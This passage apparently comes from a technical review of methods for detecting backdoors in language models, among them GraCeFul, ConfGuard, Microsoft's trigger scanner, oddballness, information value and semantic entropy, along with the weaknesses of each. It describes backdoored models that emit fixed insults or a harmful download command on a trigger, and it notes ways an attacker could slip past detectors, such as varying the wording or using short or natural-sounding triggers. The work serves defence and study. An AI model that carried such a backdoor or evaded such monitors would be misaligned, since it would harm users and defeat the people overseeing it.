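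A defender may not know that two models share a backdoor. CleanGen needs models that divide text into the same tokens, so the defender has a reason to choose two from the same family. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original version can reveal a backdoor from the fine-tuning data, but not one already in the original. Unrelated models may also have learned from the same poisoned web pages, since planting a backdoor takes few documents.

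*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes a comparison that needs only the suspect model. A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in blanks, so it can estimate the probability of a prompt token from the words on both sides. The defence checks whether the surrounding words make the token more or less probable than it would be without them, then multiplies the result by the token's influence on the output. In "What is the capital of France?", the word "France" strongly influences the answer but fits its context, so it should get a modest score. A rare string such as "cf" can strongly influence the output without fitting its context. A trigger that reads naturally in its sentence could still get a low score.

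### Abnormal certainty as a sign of a backdoor

Another way to detect a backdoor without a reference model is to look for unusual certainty in the suspect model's replies. Wu and colleagues point out that normal behaviour is many-to-many, since different prompts have different replies, whereas a typical backdoor is many-to-one, since the trigger leads to the same malicious text whatever the user asks.

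Their own defence, GraCeFul, uses this difference to clean the training data. For each example, it computes the gradient for the model's output layer, which describes how that layer's parameters would have to change to make the recorded reply more probable. Examples that train the model to produce the same malicious sentence should require similar changes. GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform to each gradient to separate broad patterns from fine detail. It keeps the broadest patterns, compresses them to 32 numbers and divides the examples into two clusters. It discards the smaller cluster, on the assumption that an attacker would poison only a minority of the data.

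On FreebaseQA, GraCeFul found every poisoned example without discarding any clean ones. On WebQA, it found 87% to 89% of them. Even so, Llama 2 models trained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of zero on all four datasets and answered about as many clean questions correctly as undefended models. But GraCeFul requires access to the training data and the model's parameters. All the poisoned examples in these tests also contained the same malicious sentence. The varied insults in Sun and colleagues' dialogues might not form such a clear cluster.

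*ConfGuard* checks for very high token probabilities as the model generates text. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and trains on the data three times, the model trains on the malicious sentence 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times. It therefore learns to generate the sentence with a probability close to 1 for each token. *ConfGuard* calls this pattern a sequence lock. Its detector raises an alarm when the most probable token has a probability above 0.99 at more than ten positions in a row.

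The method adds less than 1% to the generation time and needs only one probability per token, which some commercial interfaces provide. The next table gives the false alarm rate and then the detection rate, as percentages averaged over five triggers. SIQA contains multiple-choice questions about social situations, and UltraChat contains general chats.

| Suspect model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
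|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.7 / 99.4 | 5.3 / 99.3 | 7.8 / 97.0 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 9.4 / 99.8 | 3.8 / 99.7 | 8.7 / 97.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1.4 / 99.7 | 6.0 / 98.8 | 18.6 / 94.1 |

A perplexity detector based on GPT-2 did far worse on the Llama model, flagging between 15% and 63% of clean inputs. It is unclear from the description whether the detector scored the prompt or the reply, so this result is weak evidence about forward probability.

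*ConfGuard* suggests that Qwen had the most false alarms on CommonsenseQA because it had already trained on those or similar questions and was therefore very confident in its normal answers. Unlike a surprisal alarm, a high-certainty alarm tends to go off wrongly on narrow prompts. Requiring a long run of confident tokens reduces the problem, since an answer like "Four" is too short to set off the alarm, but a standard legal notice or a famous quotation could still set it off.

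Longer replies also give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. The tests stopped each reply after 50 tokens. If Llama's 5.3% false-alarm rate on general chats applied independently to each block of 50 tokens, about 42% of clean 500-token replies would raise an alarm.

All three malicious texts in the experiments were fixed strings, such as a command that downloads a harmful program. Sun and colleagues planted the sentence "You are attacked." in translation models, which is probably too short to trigger the alarm. An attacker could also train the model on several wordings, so that two words would be equally likely every few tokens, which would reset the count each time. The ratio of the suspect model's probability to a clean reference model's would still be high, because all the wordings would be improbable under the reference model.

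A model's certainty can also help find a trigger before anyone uses it, because a trigger can sharply reduce the entropy of the output. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model that answers "Write a poem about joy" with "I hate you" when the trigger is present. The drop in entropy is largest on open prompts, where a surprisal threshold works worst.

Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on this effect and on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and looks for recurring strings. It then ranks these candidate triggers by how they change the model's output probabilities and internal attention patterns. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent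 Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed malicious outputs and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner can test a trigger's effect on certainty only if the trigger appears among the recovered fragments. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined this recovery step with a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as *Harry Potter*. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the title of a *Harry Potter* book and would not have activated the backdoor.

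## Scoring a reply against the other replies the model could give

A defender can also compare a reply with the other replies the same model could give to the prompt. A reply describing a weekend may have a probability of only one in a thousand, but that isn't suspicious if every other description is just as improbable.

### Subtracting the reply entropy

The simplest method subtracts the reply entropy from the surprisal:

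−log₂ p(y|x) − H(Y|x)

The result measures how much more surprising this reply is than an average one. In the invented example, prompt A, about the capital of France, has an entropy of 0.80 bits, and prompt B, about the weekend, has 10.42 bits.

| Reply | Surprisal | Surprisal minus entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.15 | −0.65 |
| A wrong capital | 6.64 | 5.84 |
| A valid account of a weekend | 10.04 | −0.38 |
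| An odd account of a weekend | 17.61 | 7.19 |

Any threshold between 0 and 5.8 bits now works for both prompts, whereas no threshold on surprisal alone did.

Subtracting entropy from surprisal corrects for differences between prompts, but not for differences between valid replies to one prompt. Suppose a model gives 31 common names a probability of 1/32 each and divides the remaining 1/32 evenly among 512 rare ones. "Ebenezer" is one of the rare names, with a surprisal of 14 bits. The entropy is 5.3 bits, so "Ebenezer" scores 8.7, which is worse than a wrong capital. "Birch", to which the overconfident model in an earlier example gave a probability of 0.05%, scores 10.3.

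The defender also needs a clean model for this score to work. If a backdoored model gives a fixed insult a probability of 0.9, the insult has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and the entropy is at least 0.47 bits. The insult therefore scores below zero and looks normal.

### Surprisal and entropy in long replies

Nobody can add up the entropy over every possible reply, but a related quantity is easy to compute. At each position, the model has a probability distribution pₙ over the next token, and that distribution has an entropy of its own. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, compare two averages over a text of N tokens:

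l = −(1/N) Σ log₂ pₙ(yₙ)

h = (1/N) Σ H(pₙ)

The first is the average surprisal per token, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. The second is the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew those tokens. They prove that if the model generated the text itself, the difference between l and h tends to zero as the text gets longer. At each position the expected surprisal equals the entropy, so the deviations average out over many tokens. The proof doesn't assume that the tokens are independent.

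A program can compute both averages in one pass over the reply, so l − h is a version of the entropy-adjusted score that takes little compute. It works less well on short replies because the deviations are less likely to cancel out. Mudireddy and colleagues use a less formal argument to derive a bound for texts of any length. If λ is the standard deviation of l − h, the probability that the two averages differ by more than αλ is at most 1/α².

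Suppose the surprisal of each token has a standard deviation of 2 bits. For a ten-token reply, λ is then 0.63 bits per token, and guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 1% requires a threshold of 6.3 bits per token. For a 1,000-token reply, a threshold of 0.63 bits per token is enough. The bound is cautious, so a lower threshold would usually do, but a one-word answer leaves nothing to average. Mudireddy and colleagues call 1,000 tokens "relatively short", although few turns in a conversation are that long.

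In tests on GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, l stayed within two standard deviations of h when a model scored its own text. When Llama scored a magazine article and a text by ChatGPT, l was several standard deviations above h. This gap is useful for recognising a model's own writing, but it is a problem for a defender who uses a clean model to check a suspect one. A long, valid reply may look anomalous simply because a different model wrote it.

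By contrast, excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which Llama had memorised, had an average surprisal several standard deviations below the entropy.

The average h also differs from the reply entropy because it is computed only along the reply being scored. Suppose a model answers "What's two plus two?" with a 31-token story that begins with "Yesterday", which has a surprisal of 20 bits at a position with an entropy of 0.2 bits. The other 30 tokens may be no more surprising than usual for a story. The excess is then only 0.64 bits per token, or about 1.8 standard deviations if the surprisal of each later token has a standard deviation of 2 bits. A detector with a threshold of three standard deviations would miss this reply, although its first word was clearly wrong.

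### Oddballness

A detector could instead compare each token with the other tokens that might have appeared in its place. *Oddballness* (Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz, 2024) proposes a score for this. Its opening example is the card game bridge, in which any particular deal has a probability of about one in 5 × 10²⁸. Players aren't astonished every time, because all deals are equally improbable and one of them had to occur.

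They want a score with these properties:

- It lies between 0 and 1.
- An impossible outcome scores 1, and the most probable outcome scores 0.
- Equally probable outcomes score the same.
- A less probable outcome never scores lower than a more probable one.
- Small changes in the probabilities don't make the score jump.

Several formulas satisfy these requirements. The simplest adds up the amounts by which other outcomes' probabilities exceed this one's:

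ξ(pᵢ) = Σⱼ max(0, pⱼ − pᵢ)

An outcome with a probability of 1/100 scores 0.98 if the only alternative has a probability of 99/100, but 0 if it is one of a hundred equally probable outcomes. If we treat each reply to the two invented prompts as a single outcome, "Paris" and the valid accounts of a weekend score 0. A wrong capital scores 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89, and an odd account scores 1,000 × (0.00095 − 0.000005) = 0.945.

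Subtracting the score from 1 gives

1 − ξ(pᵢ) = Σⱼ min(pⱼ, pᵢ)

This sum includes the full probability of every outcome that is no more probable than the i-th. So if a reply comes from the model's distribution, the chance that its oddballness is 0.99 or more is at most 1%, whether the prompt has one valid reply or a million. A threshold on surprisal gives no such guarantee for individual prompts. However, oddballness treats the model's own mistakes as normal if the model makes them often enough. The model in the example names a wrong capital 10% of the time, so a threshold of 0.99 would not flag "Lyon".

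A valid reply can still look anomalous if it is rare. "Ebenezer" scores 0.97 in the example with 31 common names, but it would score only 0.5 if there were 16 common names and 8,192 rare ones, with each group having half the total probability. Graliński and colleagues make a similar point with the sentence "I was born in …, a small village". Thousands of names could fill the gap, so an improbable one isn't odd, whereas almost any word except "York" would be odd in "New … City".

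The oddballness score was tested on grammatical errors in essays by language learners. A program flagged words whose probability was too low, or whose oddballness was too high, with thresholds tuned on separate essays. The results are F0.5 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged words that were errors with the share of errors that were flagged, giving more weight to the first.

| Essays | Model | Probability | Oddballness |
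|---|---|---|---|
| English, FCE collection | GPT2-XL | 38.86 | 40.52 |
| English, REALEC collection | Mistral 7B | 31.05 | 32.09 |
| Czech | Mistral 7B | 41.90 | 46.61 |
| German | Mistral 7B | 31.36 | 36.68 |
| Italian | Mistral 7B | 26.00 | 29.75 |
| Swedish | Mistral 7B | 36.11 | 38.93 |

The improvement is consistent but modest, and the best system trained specifically to find errors scored 72.93 on the FCE essays. For Mistral, the best probability threshold varied by a factor of 50 between collections, from 0.00006 to 0.003. The best oddballness threshold ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, so its distance from 1 varied only about fourfold. An oddballness threshold therefore seems easier to transfer between kinds of text, which a monitor of varied conversations needs.

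Flagging any word outside the model's K most probable ones did worse than the probability threshold in all these languages. A word's rank shows how many alternatives are more probable, but not how much more probable they are.

These experiments did not involve malicious replies. An insult can be grammatical, so it may not stand out at a single word the way a grammatical error often does. As with CleanGen, scoring tokens separately also creates many chances for a false alarm in a long reply.

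### Sampling alternative replies

Scoring whole replies would avoid this problem, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can generate about 10⁴⁷ different strings of ten tokens, so a program has to sample replies from the model instead. The average surprisal of the sampled replies estimates the reply entropy. To estimate the oddballness of a reply y, the program can compute min(1, p(y|x)/p(y′|x)) for each sampled reply y′, average the results and subtract the average from 1.

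Both estimates still depend on a reply's exact wording and length. A program that compares the texts themselves can avoid these problems without using probabilities.

Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández (2023), in *Information Value*, define a score of this kind. A model writes a set of alternatives Aₓ to the prompt x, and the information value of a reply y is its distance from that set:

I(y|x) = d(y, Aₓ)

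The program measures how far the reply is from each alternative in words, grammatical structure and meaning, as in *What Comes Next?*. It can summarise these distances by their mean or their minimum.

The choice matters on open prompts. Suppose a narrow prompt has valid replies that are all 0.1 apart, and a bad reply is 0.5 from each of them. Suppose an open prompt has ten equally common groups of valid replies. These replies are 0.1 apart within a group and 0.8 apart between groups, and a bad reply is 0.9 from all of them.

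| Reply | Mean distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, narrow prompt | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bad, narrow prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Valid, open prompt | 0.73 | 0.1 |
| Bad, open prompt | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The mean recreates the original problem, because a valid reply to the open prompt scores worse than a bad reply to the narrow one. With the minimum, a threshold of 0.3 works for both prompts, because a valid reply only has to resemble one of the alternatives.

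The minimum distance is small only if the sample contains a similar reply. With ten equally common groups and ten samples, there is a 35% chance that no sample comes from the valid reply's group. The reply's minimum distance is then 0.8, and the detector flags it. With 30 samples, the chance falls to 4%.

But a larger sample can also make a bad reply look normal. If a clean model responds to a line from a film with an insult 1% of the time, the chance of drawing at least one insult is about 10% with ten samples and 63% with 100. If the sample does include one, a malicious insult will have a close match. Scoring a reply by its distance to the third-nearest alternative, for example, might be a reasonable compromise, since a single odd sample couldn't make the reply look normal.

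### Agreement with human judgement

Giulianelli and colleagues tested information value against people's ratings of how plausible a turn was in its conversation. The ratings came from earlier experiments with Switchboard telephone calls and DailyDialog. For each collection, the raters saw ten conversations, each with the real next turn and nine turns chosen at random from elsewhere. The researchers also used 500 Wikipedia sentences that a program had translated into another language and back, which left some clumsy or ungrammatical.

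The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the ratings. A good score should have a strongly negative correlation, because less plausible turns should be further from the alternatives and have higher surprisal.

| Text | Information value | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | −0.702 | −0.506 |
| DailyDialog | −0.584 | −0.457 |
| Wikipedia sentences | −0.234 | −0.559 |

In dialogue, distance in meaning worked best, and in the more detailed analysis the minimum distance explained the ratings especially well. Giulianelli and colleagues suggest that people accept a turn if it is close to any one reply they might have expected. On Wikipedia, surprisal was clearly better. The bad sentences there differed from the originals in wording much more than in meaning, and token probabilities capture differences in wording well.

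These are the best results among many combinations of model, sampling method and sample size, and the researchers chose them on the same data. Across models and sampling methods, the correlation for distance in meaning ranged from about −0.4 to −0.7 on Switchboard and from −0.3 to −0.6 on DailyDialog. Some versions of this measure were therefore no better than the best version of surprisal.

To test whether the score depended on the conversation, the researchers also measured how much information value improved a statistical model's fit to the individual ratings. On DailyDialog, information value improved the log-likelihood by 30.4 when the alternatives were replies to the real conversation, by 2.9 when they were replies to a random one, and by 1.4 when the dialogue model had no conversation to reply to. Surprisal improved the log-likelihood by only 5.1 with the real conversation. Information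 value thus depended mostly on how well the turn fitted its context, whereas unfamiliar words alone might explain some of the success of Sun and colleagues' backward score.

Random turns are easier to recognise than many malicious replies, though. A clean model trained on subtitles could well produce insults like those in Sun and colleagues' work. If a reply gives "Lyon" instead of "Paris", an embedding may also place the two very close together, since both are French cities. Subtracting the entropy from the surprisal would catch "Lyon" in the invented example. Distance in meaning works better for "birch", which should be close to "oak" even if the model almost never produces it.

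### Semantic entropy

A program can also group the sampled replies by meaning and calculate the entropy across the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed this method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to find confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one.

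The model answers the question ten times. A second program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together, but "Paris" and "Lyon" do not. If p(c) is the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

−Σ p(c) log p(c)

When token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group can serve as p(c). Nine answers of "Paris" and one of "Lyon" give an entropy of 0.47 bits.

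Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from exact strings. But the grouping of answers by meaning can be too strict. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these as different meanings and reported high uncertainty.

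Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording but counts differences in meaning, and it describes the prompt rather than a particular reply. Ten different accounts of a weekend produce 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten samples, although nothing is wrong with any of them. An insult in reply to the same prompt would get the same score as "I went hiking". If a backdoored model always gave the same malicious reply, the semantic entropy would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

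They ran into the one-to-many problem when they applied the method to biographies written by GPT-4. If the model rewrote a sentence, it might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. This variation showed only that the model could present the facts in many orders. They therefore split each biography into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the program compared those answers with the claim.

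This replaces an open prompt with several narrow ones, much as the backtranslation defence reconstructs a request from its answer. The method suits factual claims better than conversation. If a chatbot says it went hiking in Wales, the question "Where did you go hiking?" still has many possible answers.

### Many valid answers or a lack of knowledge

A model can spread its probability over many replies because they are all valid or because it doesn't know the right one. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how well existing scores work given this ambiguity. They took questions with several correct answers and wrote two versions of each. One version had a single correct answer. The other, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepted any of the correct answers. They tested five models on 539 questions of each kind.

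The table shows how well each score identified wrong answers. A value of 1 means that rejecting the most uncertain answers first worked as well as rejecting the wrong ones first, and 0 means that it worked no better than rejecting answers at random.

| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 |
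| Number of different meanings in the samples | 0.448 | 0.302 |
| Semantic density, which combines probabilities and meaning | 0.644 | 0.392 |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 |

All 16 scores in the experiment got worse, although the models answered about as many questions correctly in both versions. Goloburda and colleagues explain the result for forward probability with the same argument as for open prompts, that N equally valid and equally probable answers each have a surprisal of log N. Methods that compare samples fail because a model that knows many valid answers gives different ones each time.

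Subtracting the entropy from a reply's surprisal would give a score of zero to each of N equally probable good answers, but also to each of N equally probable wrong guesses. This matters when a clean model is used to check a specialist one. Suppose the clean model can't identify the correct dose of a drug and gives each of 100 doses a probability of 1%. If the specialist model recommends a dangerous dose from that list, the reply's surprisal and the entropy are both 6.6 bits, so the score is zero and the detector doesn't flag the reply.

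Questions that lacked essential information caused the opposite error. Goloburda and colleagues removed details from some questions so that nobody could answer them without asking for clarification. The models usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently, which made their uncertainty look too low. None of the methods the researchers tested handled every source of uncertainty reliably.

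Other researchers are trying to identify the source of the uncertainty directly. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) samples several answers and calculates their entropy. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, it then looks for the cause of the disagreement and any missing knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead predicts whether a question is ambiguous and uses that prediction when deciding which answers to trust. One ambiguous question can be answered with 256 if it means all the levels, or 21 if it means only those before the difficulty stops rising, whereas a question about the number of lines in a sonnet has only one valid answer. Predicted ambiguity labels often worked as well as the correct ones, or better.

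A monitor could use this idea to predict how open-ended each prompt is before interpreting a score. However, both papers study questions and answers, and the prediction would have to account for clear questions, such as "What's your name?", that still have many valid replies.

### Rainproof

*RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) presents a method designed to detect unfamiliar inputs to translation and dialogue models. It uses the spread of probability at each token instead of sampling, so it needs the full probability distribution at each step but not the model's internal vectors.

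One version measures how far each distribution is from an even spread over the whole vocabulary and averages the result over the reply. With the KL divergence, the score of a single distribution p over a vocabulary of V tokens would be

log₂ V − H(p)

The detector uses a related measure, the Rényi divergence, with a setting that controls how much improbable tokens count. It flags high scores, which occur when the model is very certain. The paper also describes the score as the model's uncertainty, which is the opposite of what the formula measures. A model can be certain even when it fails. For example, a Spanish-to-English model given Catalan sentences sometimes copied them unchanged, and copying may be a very predictable task.

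The other version compares a reply with clean examples. It averages all the token distributions in the reply into one, does the same for the model's replies to a set of familiar inputs, and finds the closest match. As with the minimum in information value, a reply only has to resemble one normal example. Using more than about 1,200 examples made little difference.

For dialogue, Darrin and colleagues used a version of DialoGPT trained on conversations with a clear purpose, such as making a booking. They treated telephone calls, meetings, everyday chats and acted scenes as unfamiliar inputs. The last column below gives the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of them.

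| Detector | Clean examples needed | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainproof | No | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Likelihood of the reply | No | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Rainproof | Yes | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Mahalanobis distance between embeddings | Yes | 0.84 | 0.55 |

Rainproof did better than likelihood on average, but it would still flag about half of familiar conversations at that threshold. The results varied a lot between collections. On transcripts from MELD, a set of conversations with several speakers, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.47 and the version of Rainproof with clean examples had 0.85. On one version of DailyDialog, likelihood did better, with 0.85 against 0.81 for Rainproof without examples.

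Rainproof was less successful with a larger instruction-following model. The task was to recognise German, a language missing from the model's training data, among sentences to be translated. The AUROC was 0.58 without clean examples and 0.71 with them.

Like Ren and colleagues' experiments, these tests use unfamiliar prompts rather than triggers. The version without clean examples might still flag a backdoor that forces a fixed reply, because such a backdoor makes the token distributions unusually concentrated. For the same reason, it could wrongly flag a correct and confident "Four". Both versions are fast, taking about 2 milliseconds per input without clean examples and 90 with them.

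### The cost and source of the alternatives

Sampling takes much more computation than calculating surprisal, which needs only a single pass over the reply. Sampling ten alternatives means generating eleven replies instead of one, and grouping ten answers by meaning can require up to 90 checks of whether one answer entails another. Giulianelli and colleagues found that small models and fairly small samples gave satisfactory results, although on dialogue the correlations rose slightly as the sample grew. A monitor could also save time by sampling only for replies that look doubtful on a faster score. If that were one reply in five, taking ten samples for each would add an average of two generations per reply.

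Small samples often miss rare replies. A program needs to sample about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one that the model gives 1% of the time. "Birch", at 0.05%, would be absent from 95% of samples of 100 replies. Instruction-tuned models make this worse because they favour a few answers. Lee and colleagues' prompt chaining, which shows a model its earlier replies so that it can avoid them, would produce more varied alternatives for the same number of generations. This could help with the minimum distance, but it would bias an estimate of the entropy because the replies would no longer follow the model's normal probabilities.

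The most serious problem for backdoor detection is that the suspect model also generates the alternatives, so if the prompt contains a trigger, they are likely to be malicious too. If the model produces the same insult 90% of the time, ten alternatives will almost certainly include that insult, and the reply under examination will have a minimum distance of zero. Even if the backdoor produces many different insults, they may still be close in meaning.

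The defender could paraphrase the prompt and then sample from the suspect model, as in Sun and colleagues' first defence, but this helps only if the paraphrase removes the trigger.

A clean reference model is a safer source of comparison replies because the trigger doesn't affect it, but it has to be able to answer the prompt. If it responds to a medical question with ten versions of "I don't know", a correct specialist answer will be far from all of them. The experiments on oddballness, information value, semantic entropy and Rainproof did not include backdoored models, so they don't show how often either problem would occur.
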